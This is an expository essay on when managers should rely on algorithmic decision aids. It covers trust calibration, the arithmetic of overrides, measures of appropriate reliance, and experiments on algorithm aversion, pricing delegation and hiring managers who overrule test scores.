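# When Managers Should Rely on Algorithms: Trust, Overrides and the Black-Box Problem

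## What it means to rely on a decision aid

A decision aid is software that gives a person a forecast, a score or a recommendation for a decision. Managers encounter these aids in most parts of a business, such as programs that estimate next week's sales or rank job applicants. A manager can act on the output, change it or ignore it, or the firm can let it take effect without a manager's involvement. Psychologists began to study this choice in the 1950s, when they compared clinicians with statistical formulas. Engineers took it up for autopilots and process control, and computer scientists now study it as human-AI decision-making.

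A manager looks after 100 machines in a plant. Every month a program checks the sensor readings and recommends whether to service each machine. The plant can treat the recommendations as advice, so nothing happens until the manager decides. It can make them the default, so the work orders go out unless she changes them. Or it can let the program issue the orders without a person approving each one first, which is called delegation. A decision that departs from the aid's recommendation is called an override.

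The arrangements differ most in what happens when the manager pays no attention. If the program only advises, her inattention delays the work. If its recommendation is the default, it goes ahead as if she had agreed. If she has delegated the decision, her attention matters only later, when she reviews the results and decides whether to keep the program. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses "human-in-the-loop" for anyone who keeps the power to override, which includes both the manager who receives advice and the manager who can stop a default. In practice, the arrangements overlap. A manager who approves all 100 recommendations every month without reading them has in effect delegated the decisions, and *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) counts even accepting a single piece of advice as a way of delegating.

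### Formulas against experts

The case for relying on such programs goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl asked whether it is better for a clinician to combine several pieces of information about a person into a prediction in her head or for a formula to do so mechanically. He found about 20 studies that had compared the two, and in practically all of them the formula did as well as the clinician or better. (The one apparent exception rested on inflated statistics.) The clinicians had the same data as the formulas, and sometimes more, and many of the formulas were not the best that a statistician could have fitted.

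Most later comparisons had similar results. Meehl's 1996 preface, quoted in Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, refers to a meta-analysis of 136 studies from many fields, no more than 5 percent of which favoured the clinician. A review of Meehl's work, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), judged that his early conclusion had held up very well. That conclusion is only that simple rules rarely do worse than experts, so ties support it too.

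These studies compared people working without a formula to formulas used alone, but a manager with a decision aid sees the program's output and can depart from it. She could do better than either alone if she knows when to depart. She could also lose the program's advantage through algorithm aversion (choosing human judgement over an algorithm that performs better) or automation bias (following an aid's output without the checking it needs). Meehl's comparisons cannot show which of these will happen.

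### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's belief that the aid will serve their goals when they cannot check everything it does. Reliance is acting on the aid's output, whatever the user believes about it. The distinction comes mainly from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that used research on trust between people to explain why operators so often use machines badly. Lee and See call trust an attitude rather than a belief. In their account, beliefs about the system shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow.

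Trust in a decision aid and reliance on it do not always go together. An operator may trust an automatic controller but leave it off because she has no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who does not trust the adviser at the bank but concludes that following the advice is still the best option. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' scores on a trust questionnaire correlated only moderately (r = 0.425) with how far they followed an AI system's recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in agreement. Surveying managers about their trust in a new forecasting tool therefore gives a firm little information about whether they use it, and it does not show whether they should use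 it.

Whether managers should rely on a decision aid depends on how good it is. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. Overtrust can lead to misuse. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost part of their benefit.

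Calibrated trust lies between the two and matches how well the aid performs in the kind of case at hand. Lee and See have two separate terms for fitting trust to the case. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates levels of capability. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. Suppose half of the 100 machines are pumps and half are presses, and the program is right for 48 of the 50 pumps but only 32 of the 50 presses. Its overall record is 80 out of 100. A manager who expects it to be right four times in five, whatever the machine, is correct about the average but trusts the program too little on pumps and too much on presses.

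Lee and See name three sources of a manager's trust in a decision aid: performance (what the system has done so far), process (how it works, and whether its method suits the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). People can infer one from another, for instance a sound method from a good record. Trust based on only one source tends to be fragile.

Many modern aids do not offer information about process. A black box is a system whose user can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. An interpretable model is simple enough for its user to follow how it computes each output. An example is a table that gives a machine two points for being over ten years old and three for a rise in vibration, and recommends a service at four points. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that is produced afterward, such as a chart of the sensor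 readings that seem to have counted most, and it may not match how the system computed the output. How much a manager loses by relying on a black box is disputed, but she can check an aid's record of performance whether or not it is a black box.

### When an override pays

Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Nobody does this perfectly, so it is useful to ask whether a manager's overrides improve decisions overall.

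Suppose the manager overrides 20 recommendations from the program that is right for 80 of the 100 machines. The question for each machine has only two answers, so an override corrects a wrong recommendation and turns a right one into a mistake. If she picks the 20 at random, she can expect to override 16 right recommendations and 4 wrong ones, which lowers accuracy from 80% to 68%. If she picks better, and 12 of the 20 are wrong, she corrects 12 answers and spoils 8, and accuracy rises to 84%.

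| The manager's 20 overrides | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fall on right recommendations | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Fall at random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Half fall on wrong recommendations | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| 12 fall on wrong recommendations | 12 | 8 | 84 |
| All fall on wrong recommendations | 20 | 0 | 100 |

Schoeffer and colleagues put the same bookkeeping into general form. The aid's own accuracy is the share of right recommendations that the person follows plus the share of right ones that she overrides. Final accuracy is the share of right recommendations that she follows plus the share of wrong ones that she overrides. Subtract one from the other, and the effect of having a person there is the share of good overrides minus the share of bad ones. If *a* is the aid's accuracy, *o* the share of cases overridden and *q* the share of those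 overrides in which the aid was wrong, then

final accuracy = *a* + *o*(2*q* − 1).

The bracket is positive only if *q* is above one half. So when both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, overrides reduce the total harm only if the aid is wrong in more than half of the overridden cases.

The number of overrides is therefore almost no guide to their value. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) give the example of an aid that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. Accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations the person overrides. A head office that sees only an override rate of 20% cannot tell whether its managers are making the system's decisions better or worse.

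The formula also shows why overriding gets harder as aids improve. To improve on a program with 80% accuracy, the manager has to find a group of cases in which it fails more than two and a half times as often as usual. With 90% accuracy, it has to fail more than five times as often. The more accurate program also makes only 10 errors in 100 recommendations. If she still overrides 20 of those 100 out of habit each month, she can at best correct all 10 errors and spoil 10 right answers, for no net gain.

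A manager who knows where the aid is weak can still do harm by overriding it. The program in the example was wrong for 18 of the 50 presses, or 36%. If she overrode 20 press recommendations at random, she would correct about 7 errors and replace about 13 correct recommendations with wrong ones. This would do less damage than overriding recommendations for all kinds of machines at random, but it would still make the decisions worse overall, because the program is wrong about presses less than half the time. To pass the 50% threshold, she needs a reason to doubt the recommendation for a particular press.

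Such reasons come in two forms. One is private information, which helps predict the outcome and is available to the person but not to the algorithm. The manager may have heard a bearing grind, or she may know that an electrician replaced a sensor yesterday and that its readings are meaningless. The other is a pattern in the aid's mistakes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which a person can learn to recognise, from random ones, which she cannot. If all the errors are random, she cannot judge case by case when the aid is wrong, and the sensible policy is to follow whichever is right more often, the person or the program.

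All this assumes that the two kinds of mistake cost the same, and in business they seldom do. Say that a needless service costs €1,000, while a breakdown costs €9,000 more than the service that would have prevented it. The program recommends leaving a machine alone, and the manager wonders whether to service it anyway. If the program is wrong, her override saves €9,000. If it is right, her override wastes €1,000. She comes out ahead on average when *q* × 9,000 is greater than (1 − *q*) × 1,000, that is, when the chance that the program is wrong exceeds 10%. In general the threshold is

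cost of a bad override ÷ (cost of a bad override + saving from a good one),

which gives one half when the two amounts are equal. For the opposite override, where the program recommends a service and she wants to skip it, the amounts change places and the threshold is 90%. She should add a service on a modest suspicion and cancel one only when she is nearly certain.

Unequal costs can make random overrides profitable. Suppose that all 20 of her random overrides add a service, and that the program was wrong in 4 of those cases. Accuracy drops to 68, as before, but she spends €16,000 on needless services and saves €36,000 on breakdowns, a gain of €20,000. The gain comes from a flaw in the program, not from her judgement. If one in five of its "leave it alone" recommendations ends in a breakdown, the program recommends too few services at these prices, and the remedy is to move its cut-off for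 every machine. After that change, a machine that the program would leave alone has a chance of failure below 10%, based on the sensor data, and the manager again needs some fact of her own to justify an override.

The threshold of one half also applies only to yes-or-no questions. If the program chooses among five suppliers, a manager who correctly spots an error can still replace it with another wrong choice. Her overrides help only if her choices in those cases are right more often than the program's.

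### Measuring appropriate reliance

It is hard to observe whether a person relies on an aid appropriately. If the manager and the program both favour servicing a machine and it gets serviced, the record shows agreement, but she may have ignored the program. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance only for cases of disagreement, as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI recommendation when the human recommendation differs from it. This measures how much people rely on an aid, but not whether they do so in the right cases.

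Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures of reliance on advice. A participant first judges a case alone, then sees the advice, then gives a final answer. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which the participant switches to the right answer, out of those where the first judgement was wrong and the advice right. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which the participant keeps the right answer, out of those where the first judgement was right and the advice wrong. Neither measure means much without the other, because somebody who always follows advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and somebody who never follows it scores the reverse.

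The two measures also show whether the person adds anything to the program. Suppose that the plant manager, working alone, would be right about 70 machines. In 20 cases she starts out wrong and the program is right, and in 10 cases she starts out right and the program is wrong, so the program alone would be right about 80. She corrects half of her 20 mistakes (relative AI reliance of 0.5), keeps 8 of her 10 good judgements (relative self-reliance of 0.8) and changes nothing where she and the program agree. She ends up right about 78 machines. That is better than her own 70 but two fewer than the program's 80, because she resisted bad advice in 8 cases and rejected good advice in 10. Had she accepted good advice in 14 of the 20 cases, she would have been right about 82, more than either could achieve alone. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the combined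 result is better than both, which is a demanding standard.

Their experiment fell short of it. The 199 participants in the final analysis judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a program that was 86% accurate in general but right on only half of the reviews the researchers had selected. Participants who saw only the advice had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. For the others, the program also highlighted the words that had influenced its output, and their figures were 38.9% and 69.5%. Only the rise in relative AI reliance was statistically significant, and barely so.

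Participants who saw only the advice changed their minds about equally often whether it was right or wrong. They switched to right advice in 29.6% of cases and gave up 28.1% of their own right answers when the advice was wrong. This looks like stubbornness, so it is doubtful that the 71.9% of right answers they kept shows they could tell when the advice was wrong, as Schemmer and colleagues suggest. Participants who also saw highlighted words may have had some discernment, since their figures were 38.9% and 30.5%. The task was also poorly suited to testing for discernment, because people do little better than chance at spotting fake reviews.

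Other experiments show how a single score can mislead. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features alone, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. Reporting only the gain would have made the examples look like a success. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. Yet participants got no better at catching errors, overriding wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.

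*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that measure appropriate reliance by what people do, and found no agreement on what to measure. Ten studies used the pair of measures just described. Another ten counted reliance as appropriate when people accepted right advice and rejected wrong advice, whatever they had thought beforehand. Under that measure, a person who was right from the start and ignored the advice still got credit for relying on it well. The remaining two measured how far the technology dominates the person, whether the effect is good or bad.

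The participants are a more serious problem for drawing lessons for business. In 20 of the 22 studies they were lay people or crowd workers, and many of the tasks were unrelated to what they knew. Such people have little private information, one of the main things that could make an override worthwhile, so the experiments probably understate what an experienced manager can add. Raees and Papangelis also note that seven studies only simulated the AI system, that most research has dealt with accept-or-reject choices with a known answer, and that studies tend to measure isolated interactions. A manager, by contrast, works with the same tool for months, sees some of its results and adjusts.

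The paired measures are also hard to use in practice, because they need a first judgement and people at work rarely write one down before they see the program's recommendation. Asking them to do so changes their behaviour. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that participants became anchored to their first answers, which may be why they followed so little good advice. A firm's own records usually hold the recommendation and the final decision, and sometimes the outcome. These are enough for the override arithmetic if the outcome shows whether the manager or the program was right, but often it does not. If a manager services a machine against the program's recommendation and it then runs well, it might have run just as well without the service.

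Benk and Sokol object more generally to the whole approach. They argue that calibrated trust makes sense only when there is a right answer to check the aid against, that benchmark doesn't change, and the goals and options are settled before anyone consults the aid. Their example is a hiker in fog whose app correctly identifies the shorter path, but that path has no shelter from the coming storm, so distance was the wrong thing to ask about. The objection is weaker for the routine decisions that most decision aids handle, such as how many loaves to order or which machine to service, because the question stays the same from month to month and many of the answers eventually become known. It is much stronger for a board that asks a program whether to build a second plant.

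## Forecasters who abandon a model after seeing it err

A manager who checks a decision aid against results will find mistakes, because no method can predict sales or staff performance perfectly. Her decision to use it should depend on whether she would have made fewer mistakes herself. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people make that comparison in five experiments with 2,367 participants.

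### Betting on a model or on oneself

In the first experiment, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory played MBA admissions officers. They read the application data of real former students, such as test scores, interview quality and work experience, and forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model that used the same data, so the participants had no information that the model lacked.

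Three of the four groups began with 15 practice cases. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, another made its own forecasts and saw the true results, and a third saw both sets of forecasts. The fourth group had no practice. Everyone then made a single choice for ten more students, deciding whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay. Each forecast within five percentiles of the true result earned them $1.

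Betting on the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Most people who knew nothing about the model's performance bet on it, but most of those who had seen it perform bet on the human forecasts instead. Seeing human forecasts err did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on them. Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts had seen the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, though in one of the four experiments that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

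Seeing the model err also put people off when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so the effect was not specific to people protecting their own. It also appeared outside student admissions. In the largest experiment, 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of departing air passengers, with errors almost twice as large as the model's. Among participants who thought the model more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had, a modest drop.

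The participants' estimates of accuracy help to explain the choice. In the admissions experiment, people who had skipped the practice thought the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, but the average pay implies a true figure of about 18%. People who had watched only the model gave a lower estimate of 28%. But they thought they themselves would succeed 33% of the time, when the true figure for participants was about 14%. Because they had not seen their own errors, they made a worse decision despite judging the model more accurately. A manager who receives a monthly report on a forecasting tool's misses, but none on her own, is in the same position.

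People who saw both the model's record and their own were still among the least likely to choose the model, even though they put it at 37% and themselves at 32%. Among people who were equally confident in the two, most bet on the human. They seem to have wanted a clear advantage before giving up their own judgement, and the model's lead over 15 cases did not persuade them.

### Allowing small adjustments

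In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, the same researchers (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) looked for a remedy. They asked people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test, and told them that a model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. If they chose the model, some participants had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits.

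| What people could do if they chose the model | Laboratory, 288 people | Online, 816 people |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 32% chose it | 47% chose it |
| Replace 10 of its 20 forecasts | 73% | not tested |
| Move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Move each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

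Letting people adjust a forecast by at most two percentiles gives them almost no control over it when it is typically off by 17.5. This option still raised the share choosing the model by 21 percentage points, nearly as much as a limit of ten did. People did not use the full adjustment allowed, and those with a limit of two moved the forecasts by 1.3 percentiles on average.

A third experiment tested whether this willingness persists after feedback. The researchers assigned each of the 818 participants a method for making ten forecasts, told them their average error, and then let them choose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% chose to use the model in some form. Among those who had been free to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it unchanged in the second, compared with 12% of those who had been assigned to use it unchanged in the first.

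The adjustments added little accuracy. In the second round, people who could move the model's forecasts by up to ten percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, while people who used its forecasts unchanged were off by 18.2. Those who could change the forecasts without limit were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model were off by 24.5. People had partly chosen their own groups, so the comparison is imperfect. But if the same errors applied to the laboratory participants in the table, the average error across all participants would be about 22.5 when they were offered a fixed model, which 32% chose, and about 19.5 when they were offered one they could adjust by ten percentiles, which 76% chose. Nearly all of the improvement would come from people who would otherwise have rejected the model.

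This may not be specific to algorithms. In a further experiment, letting people adjust forecasts raised the share who would use another person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use an algorithm's from 46% to 69%. The two increases did not differ significantly. People apparently dislike committing to any forecast that they know is imperfect and can't adjust.

### Giving more weight to an algorithm

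Other researchers found people leaning towards algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked participants for an estimate, gave them advice, and then asked for a final estimate. Their measure, weight of advice, is how far the person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

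Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 200 boxes of strawberries, a program forecasts 260, and she orders 227. The two forecasts differ by 60 boxes, and she moved 27 boxes toward the program's, so she gave its advice a weight of 27/60, or 0.45. If she had ordered 218, the weight would have been 0.30. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

Those two weights are the averages from the first experiment by Logg and colleagues. Participants guessed how heavy a man was from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. People who thought an algorithm had produced it gave it a weight of 0.45, and people who thought it was the average guess of earlier participants gave it 0.30. The pattern was similar when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one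 stranger would find another (0.38 against 0.26). On average, the 119 researchers who predicted the result of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer the human advice.

These results contradict the 2015 experiments less than the two titles suggest. Logg and colleagues never showed their participants the algorithm making a mistake. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, most participants who had not seen the model perform also chose it. People seem to trust an algorithm at first and to lose some of that trust when they see it err.

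The experiments also differed in what they compared the algorithm with. In the photograph, song and attraction experiments, Logg and colleagues compared algorithmic advice with advice from strangers, whereas most participants in the 2015 experiments compared a model with themselves. People discount advice from almost any source in favour of their own first estimate. When Logg and colleagues made participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Managers usually face this choice, because the software would replace their own forecasts.

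A weight of 0.45 is still low. People should usually move halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5, when the adviser is about as accurate as they are, and the near-perfect advice in the photograph experiment deserved more. So the participants preferred the algorithm to other people but still relied on it too little. An all-or-nothing choice between the model's forecasts and one's own can hide this partial reliance, because someone who would move 45% of the way towards the model may keep her own forecasts if she has to choose.

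It is less clear whether the type of task matters. Earlier studies that Logg and colleagues review found that people preferred friends to recommendation software for books, films and jokes, and a doctor to a computer for advice on an operation. But participants gave more weight to the algorithm in the song and attraction forecasts, even though these were about taste. The quality of the human alternative may explain more than the subject of the question, because the earlier studies compared algorithms with friends who knew the person or a trained doctor, and the newer ones used anonymous strangers.

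In the last experiment by Logg and colleagues, national security professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and this made their forecasts less accurate. This result is the closest to a manager's situation. Experience can give a manager good reasons to depart from a model, but it can also make her confident when she has no such reasons.

### Recommending a price or setting it

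The choice that most resembles delegation at work comes from *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), a laboratory experiment with 300 participants in Germany. Each participant ran a firm and competed with one other firm to sell the same product to 60 simulated buyers. The buyers would pay at most 4 and all bought from the cheaper firm, or split evenly if the prices were equal. If both firms charged 4, each earned 120 a round. A firm that undercut the other by charging 3 earned 180 in that round but risked a price war.

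The researchers offered 200 of the participants an algorithm that had learned in simulations to charge 4. If the rival undercut it, the algorithm dropped its price to 1, then returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. Two firms that both let it set their prices would therefore earn the highest possible joint profit, at their customers' expense. Participants played five games of many rounds each and decided before each game whether to use the algorithm. If they chose to use it, half of the 200 had to let it set every price in that game, while the other half received its price as a recommendation they could change. The remaining 100 participants had no algorithm.

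Adoption of the algorithm averaged about 53% in the group that had to hand over the decision and 82% in the group that could override it, with a range of 45% to 86% across the games and both groups. It fell by about five percentage points a game in the first group and two in the second. This fits the finding that people want some control, and extends it to a setting with a competitor.

Many participants adopted the algorithm but often overrode it to undercut their rival. When it recommended a low price after an undercut, they tended to follow, but they did not reliably go back up when it recommended 4 again. In the final game, the average market price was about 3.1 with no algorithm, 2.7 where people could delegate to it, and only 2.2 where they received recommendations. This last group had adopted the algorithm most readily, yet ended up furthest from the price it was meant to sustain. The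 forecasting experiments prevented this kind of damage by limiting adjustments, but this experiment set no such limits.

The decline in adoption is hard to attribute to aversion to error alone. The algorithm's profit depended on what the other firm did, and under full delegation both firms used it in only about a quarter of the markets after the first game. Some participants may have reasonably concluded that it earned less against a human rival than they had hoped.

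People are also reluctant to give up control when no money is involved. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 people three AI advisers' answers to everyday moral dilemmas, then asked which adviser, if any, they would use for new tasks. Participants rejected all three in 12% of choices about consulting an adviser and 38% of choices about letting one act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so these figures reflect only what people say they would permit. A manager under time pressure may permit more.

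### Whether the combination does better

Getting people to use an algorithm is worthwhile only if the result improves. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare experiments with different scales, they expressed each comparison as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

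On average, the combination did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but where the AI was better, it did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54).

One study in the sample shows the split across two tasks with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%). People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Per hundred answers, people's overrides spoiled four more than they corrected on the reviews, and corrected 17 more than they spoiled on the birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when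 to trust themselves.

They also found no significant difference when the AI gave an explanation or stated its confidence. Tasks that required a choice among fixed options showed a loss (*g* = −0.27), while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain too uncertain to distinguish from zero (*g* = 0.19). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between people and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but also very uncertain.

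The results varied enormously between experiments, so −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular firm. It also describes systems from 2023 or earlier, which were much weaker than those available in 2026. The split between tasks where human judgement helped and tasks where it did harm is more likely to last than the average. As AI overtakes people at a task, that task moves from the first group to the second, unless the person has information that the system lacks.

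### From small bonuses to managers' decisions

Participants in the forecasting experiments lost little by choosing themselves over the model, an average of 40 cents in the admissions task and about 20 cents in the airline task. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied the bonus rule, and people were less willing to use the model when the rule made success easier, apparently because they became more confident in themselves. But experiments with bonuses of a few dollars cannot show how a manager would choose when she could lose her budget over a bad forecast. She might compare her record with the model's more carefully. She might also fear blame for an error by a program she could have overruled, and the experiments did not test this because no participant had a superior to answer to.

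The participants also had no private information, so rejecting the model was a mistake on average. A manager may have such information. In their follow-up, Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large adjustments may then improve accuracy and that tight limits on adjustments may not help.

There is some evidence that professionals underuse algorithms too. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 149 professional forecasters, in fields from cosmetics to banking, which found that many did not use algorithms or gave them too little weight. Managers may also be attached to an old rule rather than to their own judgement, as Zara's country managers were when they received a markdown tool.

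The workplace situation closest to these experiments is a short pilot, in which managers watch a new tool for a few weeks and then decide whether to keep it. They will see it make mistakes, and the experiments give good reason to expect that some will reject a tool that forecasts better than they do. A firm can ask managers to write down their own forecasts for the same cases, so that both sets of errors are on record. Such a record was not enough to persuade people in the laboratory, so the firm can also let managers adjust the tool's forecasts within a narrow range at first, and widen the range for those whose adjustments improve the forecasts.

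## Hiring managers and food inspectors who overruled a score

The laboratory forecasters had no information that the model lacked, so on average they lost money by rejecting it. Hiring managers and food inspectors may have such information, because managers interview the applicants and inspectors have been inside the kitchens. If so, their overrides could improve on the score. To check this, a researcher needs to know what would have happened if the managers and inspectors had made the choices they rejected, and employers rarely have that information.

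### A job test at 15 firms

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that bought the same job test for the same kind of low-skilled service work. The paper does not name the job, but compares it to data entry, marking standardised tests and answering calls. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, their personality and how they would handle situations at work. An algorithm then scored their answers, based on how earlier workers had answered and later performed. It rated about 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow (moderate) and 20% red (low). The firms encouraged hiring managers to take the colour into account but let them hire whomever they preferred.

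The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. The median worker left after 99 days, and the firms paid for several weeks of training first, so early departures were expensive. Among workers who had already left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

The firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, so the researchers could compare people who started in the same month with and without it. Comparing hires before and after the test would mislead, because recent hires have had less time to build up tenure. Testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25%, and raised the chance of staying a year by 7.5 percentage points. These figures come from a 2017 revision. *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* (2016), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the first version, gives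 a gain of about 15%.

Managers kept the final say throughout, so the gain shows that the test contained useful information and that at least some managers used it, but not whether they would have done better to follow it every time. To find that out, the researchers had to measure how often each manager overruled the test.

They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant and left a green one unhired, or hired a red applicant and left a yellow or green one unhired. Some groups of applicants make exceptions more likely than others, and a manager whose applicants are all green cannot make any. So the researchers divided the count by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made:

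exception rate = [yellows hired × greens not hired + reds hired × (greens not hired + yellows not hired)] ÷ maximum possible.

Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has made four exceptions, because she hired the yellow over the four remaining greens. The most she could have made is 16, by hiring both reds over the eight better-rated applicants. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%, close to the average of 22% across the nearly 3,700 groups of applicants in the data.

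### The applicants nobody hired

Judging these exceptions requires comparing each yellow applicant hired with the green applicant the manager turned down. That green applicant never started work, so nobody knows how long he would have stayed. He may have been rude at the interview or mentioned that he was moving away in a month. The greens who were hired stayed longer than the yellows who were hired, which makes the exceptions look like mistakes, but those greens are a poor guide to the one turned down because managers had reasons to choose them.

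Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision they want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can see. It affects any firm that tries to learn from its own records. A bank, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid a loan.

Hoffman and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing managers instead of applicants. If managers make exceptions only when they know something useful, those who make more exceptions should make better hires. If their hires are worse, some of the exceptions must come from bias or error. The comparison is fair only if the managers choose from similar applicants, so the researchers compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the number of applicants, the share each manager hired, and the shares of greens and yellows among the applicants.

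Managers who made more exceptions had worse hires. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about ten percentage points), her hires' tenure was 6% shorter. Tenure would be about 15% longer at a firm where every manager made exceptions at the 10th-percentile rate than at one where every manager made them at the 90th-percentile rate. The gain from introducing the test was also smaller where managers made more exceptions. It was about 26% (0.23 log points) at a location with an average exception rate, but only about 9% (0.09 log points) at a location one standard deviation above average.

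The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. But the result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely.

They also observed some of the rejected applicants, because the firm sometimes hired people whom a manager had passed over in an earlier month. Passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, a difference too uncertain to mean much. The differences were clearer when managers had chosen reds. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds chosen ahead of them, and passed-over yellows about 12% longer. The firm did eventually hire these people, so they may have been better than the applicants it never hired. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that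 managers chose reds because they had spotted hidden strengths.

The evidence against frequent exceptions is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't show that managers should never make them. Even managers with low exception rates made some, and those may have been good decisions. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by the economist Alex Frankel in which a firm sometimes does best by capping the number of exceptions, so that managers save them for the cases they feel surest about. They also warn that limits could demoralise managers and would hurt those who have useful information.

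The setting may also have been unfavourable to human judgement. The work was simple and solitary, so interviewers had little to notice about teamwork. The hiring managers generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their hiring mistakes. A head chef who works beside her recruits every day gets much better feedback.

### Recruiters with a better aid

Managers who overrule a good test too often would have less reason to object to a better one, but they would also have less reason to pay attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua built a formal model of this problem and tested it on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés with the help of an AI system whose quality varied between recruiters. In the model, people make less effort as the AI improves, so a very good AI can lead to worse joint decisions than a weaker one.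 According to a Harvard summary, recruiters with the lower-quality AI were indeed less likely to automatically select the candidate it recommended.

The task avoided the selective labels problem. Collins (2024) explains in *Human-AI collaboration* that recruiters had to assess applicants' mathematical ability, and that the data came from an international test of adult skills. The right answer was therefore available for the applicants they rejected as well as those they chose.

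The experiment is consistent with the study of the job test, because a manager can override too often when she has a strong opinion and check too little when she has none. A recruiter who has nothing to add to an AI that is better than she is loses nothing by accepting its choice without reading the résumé. Inattention does harm when she could have caught an error, so the harm depends on what she knows and how bad the remaining errors are.

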